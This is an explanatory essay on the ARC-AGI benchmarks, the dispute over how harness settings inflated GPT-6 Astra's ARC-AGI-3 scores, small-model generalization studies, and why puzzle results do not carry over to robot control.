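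According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition built around these puzzles, two people scored 97% and 98% on the secret set and together solved all of it. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve every puzzle, but not that a typical person can, since a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would still qualify.

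Language models have nearly exhausted both sets. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### A game without instructions

The first two sets give the solver all the relevant information at once. The third, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. It consists of small turn-based games on a coloured grid, and the player receives no rules or goal.

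One of these environments, s5i5, contains coloured mechanisms that the player can lengthen, shorten or rotate by clicking on certain cells. A new player doesn't know this, so they have to click on something, see what changes and gradually work out which cell controls which mechanism. They must also guess which arrangement completes the level, then plan the clicks that produce it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the organisers tested about 500 members of the public, whom they had not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. In the scoring rule that ARC Prize published with the benchmark, a completed level earns

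score = (human baseline / player's actions)²

up to a maximum. If the baseline is 20 actions, a player who takes 40 scores 25% and one who takes 200 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The rule follows Chollet's argument by penalising the experience a player needs as well as failure.

A total score can therefore be hard to interpret. A score of 62.7% could mean that a model completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline on 62.7% of equally weighted levels and failed the rest. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score of 100% does not represent average human performance.

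### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March 2026, the best model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.37%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. ARC Prize rescored the results in April, which put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Scores then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
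| March, as rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model the current grid and passes the model's chosen action to the game. It also controls how much of the earlier play goes into the next request. A language model's weights keep no record of the game, so the model can use only the earlier play included in the request.

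OpenAI examined the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it, a technique called compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

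ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter retains the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. That is 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness.

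Because the same model got both scores, much of its trouble with the Standard harness came from losing what it had already worked out. The human testers could remember their earlier thoughts, so the adapter matches their conditions more closely. The Standard harness is better for comparing models. Between July and September, the best OpenAI score on it rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a large improvement but much smaller than the widely repeated jump from 7.8% to 99.9%.

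Some critics treat the adapter as a kind of cheating. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as proprietary scaffolding that rival developers can't use. But Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports them and their cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out any harness designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. This distinction seems sensible, because retaining a model's reasoning gives it no information about the puzzles, whereas a custom harness, such as the one that took Claude to 97.1% on a single game soon after the launch, may contain part of the solution.

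Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, both from November. It does not name the harness used for these scores. However, its listed GPT-6 score of 99.95% matches the adapter result, so the Google and Anthropic scores may not be Standard results either.

### What GPT-6 Astra did in the games

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model had worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

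Astra's notes suggest how it did this. In s5i5, it invented a shorthand for the length of each mechanism, the position of each control and the order of its planned moves. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze-like game. It then added programs for the combat rules and the moving guards, and checked their predictions against what happened.

This is hard to reconcile with Lovelace's view that a person must supply the procedure for each new kind of problem. People supplied the general training method, but the model worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game and wrote the procedure itself.

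Gary Marcus, who devised the copying task, has argued for years that AI systems need symbolic models of this kind. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive and a vindication, but says nobody knows how robust the ability is. He expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize also says the result does not prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness.

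### Practice with the format

The test games were secret, but anyone can learn their format by playing 25 public games. People and machines had already played more than a million games by the time ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A developer could create thousands of similar games and train a model on them with reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning, but the article also mentions targeted training as a possible cause.

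A model that had practiced on similar games would still have to discover the rules of each secret game, just as a person who has played many video games still has to learn the next one. Its scores would therefore still have value, but they would support only the conclusion that it learns new games of this sort quickly, not that it learns new things quickly in general.

It also shows a gap between the benchmark and Chollet's measure. The score counts the actions a model takes in a game but not its earlier experience, which for a leading model includes a large part of what people have written and possibly many practice games. Human testers have prior experience too, though far less. Astra learned more efficiently than people by ARC-AGI-3's count, but its efficiency on Chollet's full measure is unknown. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for nearly 1,500 attempts at ARC Prize's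 basic rate of about $12.78 a game.

Secrecy keeps the exact games out of the training data, but their elements, such as mazes and patrolling guards, are common in video games and in text about them, so a model may still have trained on similar material. The dispute over π0.7's "unseen" air fryer involved the same problem, but outsiders cannot search OpenAI's training data at all.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ends. This is only a partial check on how the model handles new puzzles, because the game is a sequel and players have written a great deal about the original.

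### Small models with known training data

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a small model from scratch, because they then know exactly what data it learned from. Several studies that did this found that performance fell sharply on cases just outside the training data.

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained neural networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into lists of actions. When they assigned commands to training and test sets at random, the network got 99.8% of the test commands right. They then trained networks on every kind of command for verbs such as "walk" and "run", but included "jump" only on its own. The best network correctly translated 1.2% of the longer commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice".

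Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them solve problems unlike those they were trained on. Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) with a tiny language model that changed four-letter strings by replacing the letters or moving them around. It was always right on the sequences of changes it had practised. On a new combination of the same two changes, it was right 0.01% of the time, and it failed on strings one letter longer or shorter. A little extra training on the new cases fixed these failures.

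In a 2023 study of in-context learning, Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on sets of points from several families of mathematical functions, including linear functions and sine waves. Given new points in its prompt, the model could tell which family they came from and predict the next value almost as well as possible. But it did badly when a function combined two families, as one would expect if training had given such mixtures almost no probability.

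Zhao's result doesn't show that leading models also fail as soon as they leave their training data. Zhao's model had only a few operations to learn from, so little in its training taught it that operations can be combined in different ways. A large model trains on millions of different tasks, and in 2023 Lake and Baroni showed that this kind of variety can help even a small network. They trained one on a stream of tasks in which word meanings kept changing, so that it had to work them out from examples in the prompt. Its error rate on the "jump" test fell below 1%, but it still failed every time on outputs longer than those in its training.

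GPT-5.6's results in July show how hard it is to find the same pattern in a large model. It scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, which has a new format. OpenAI then made two changes to the harness that nearly tripled the model's score on the public games, to 38.3%, so a good part of the drop came from lost memory. The higher score was still ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, so the new format probably caused some of the drop too. Some smaller models still have a similar gap. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

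The small studies therefore show why a model can fail on a case that looks easy, but they don't show where a much larger model will fail. Astra's results rule out the simplest prediction, that it would fail on every game it had not trained on, but it may still only be recombining a very large stock of familiar parts. To find out whether a large model can do more, a developer would have to train one without certain kinds of game mechanic in its data, then test it on those mechanics. No developer appears to have published such a test for a leading model.

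### Why puzzle scores do not carry over to robots

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested nine of them on a simulated humanoid robot in November 2026. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 trials. All nine got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none put any laundry in the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack.

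Part of the explanation is that training text describes what a washing machine is for, but rarely how hard to squeeze a wet sock or how to move the fingers when it slips. Results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, fit this explanation. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, GPT-6 Astra excelled at tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. Specialised robot models had the opposite strengths. Astra briefly led the ranking because enough of the tasks needed knowledge.

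Speed is another obstacle. ARC-AGI-3 pauses until the player moves, but a robot that is losing its balance keeps falling while the model computes. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about one command every 12 milliseconds. The language models they tested took 2.5 to 5 seconds per command, which is 200 to 400 times too slow, so the researchers paused the simulator while the models computed. Even with these pauses, no model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up.

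A robot arm on a fixed base can wait safely between movements, so speed matters less. But in the same study, models that directly controlled a simulated arm completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO. Newer models do better. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes GPT-6 Astra painting a picture with a cheap arm after five attempts, though the model still paused for seconds at a time between movements.

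The software between model and robot also affects performance. Laurente-Ticong describes a test with real robot arms in which the company Robocurve let Astra send several commands at once and adjust the speed of movement. Its success at standing three bottles upright rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

Mistakes can also do more harm with a real robot than in a game. A wrong click in ARC-AGI-3 lowers the score slightly and reveals something about the game, so experimenting is worthwhile. Berman and colleagues found that newer models owed much of their advantage on simple control tasks to this kind of learning. In a new pinball-like game, for example, several generations of Claude did about equally well on average on their first attempts, and the newer models did better only on later ones. A real robot may not get another attempt.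 When Artificial Analysis put a breakable dish in its simulation and warned the models that it was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

One way around these obstacles is to let a language model choose the steps and a trained robot policy carry them out, as Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA did for long tasks. Berman and colleagues let a language model accept or override the movements of a vision-language-action model. This supervision made the system perform worse overall than the robot policy alone, although the best language models came close to matching it. On tasks the policy could not do by itself, the strongest of these language models improved the result.
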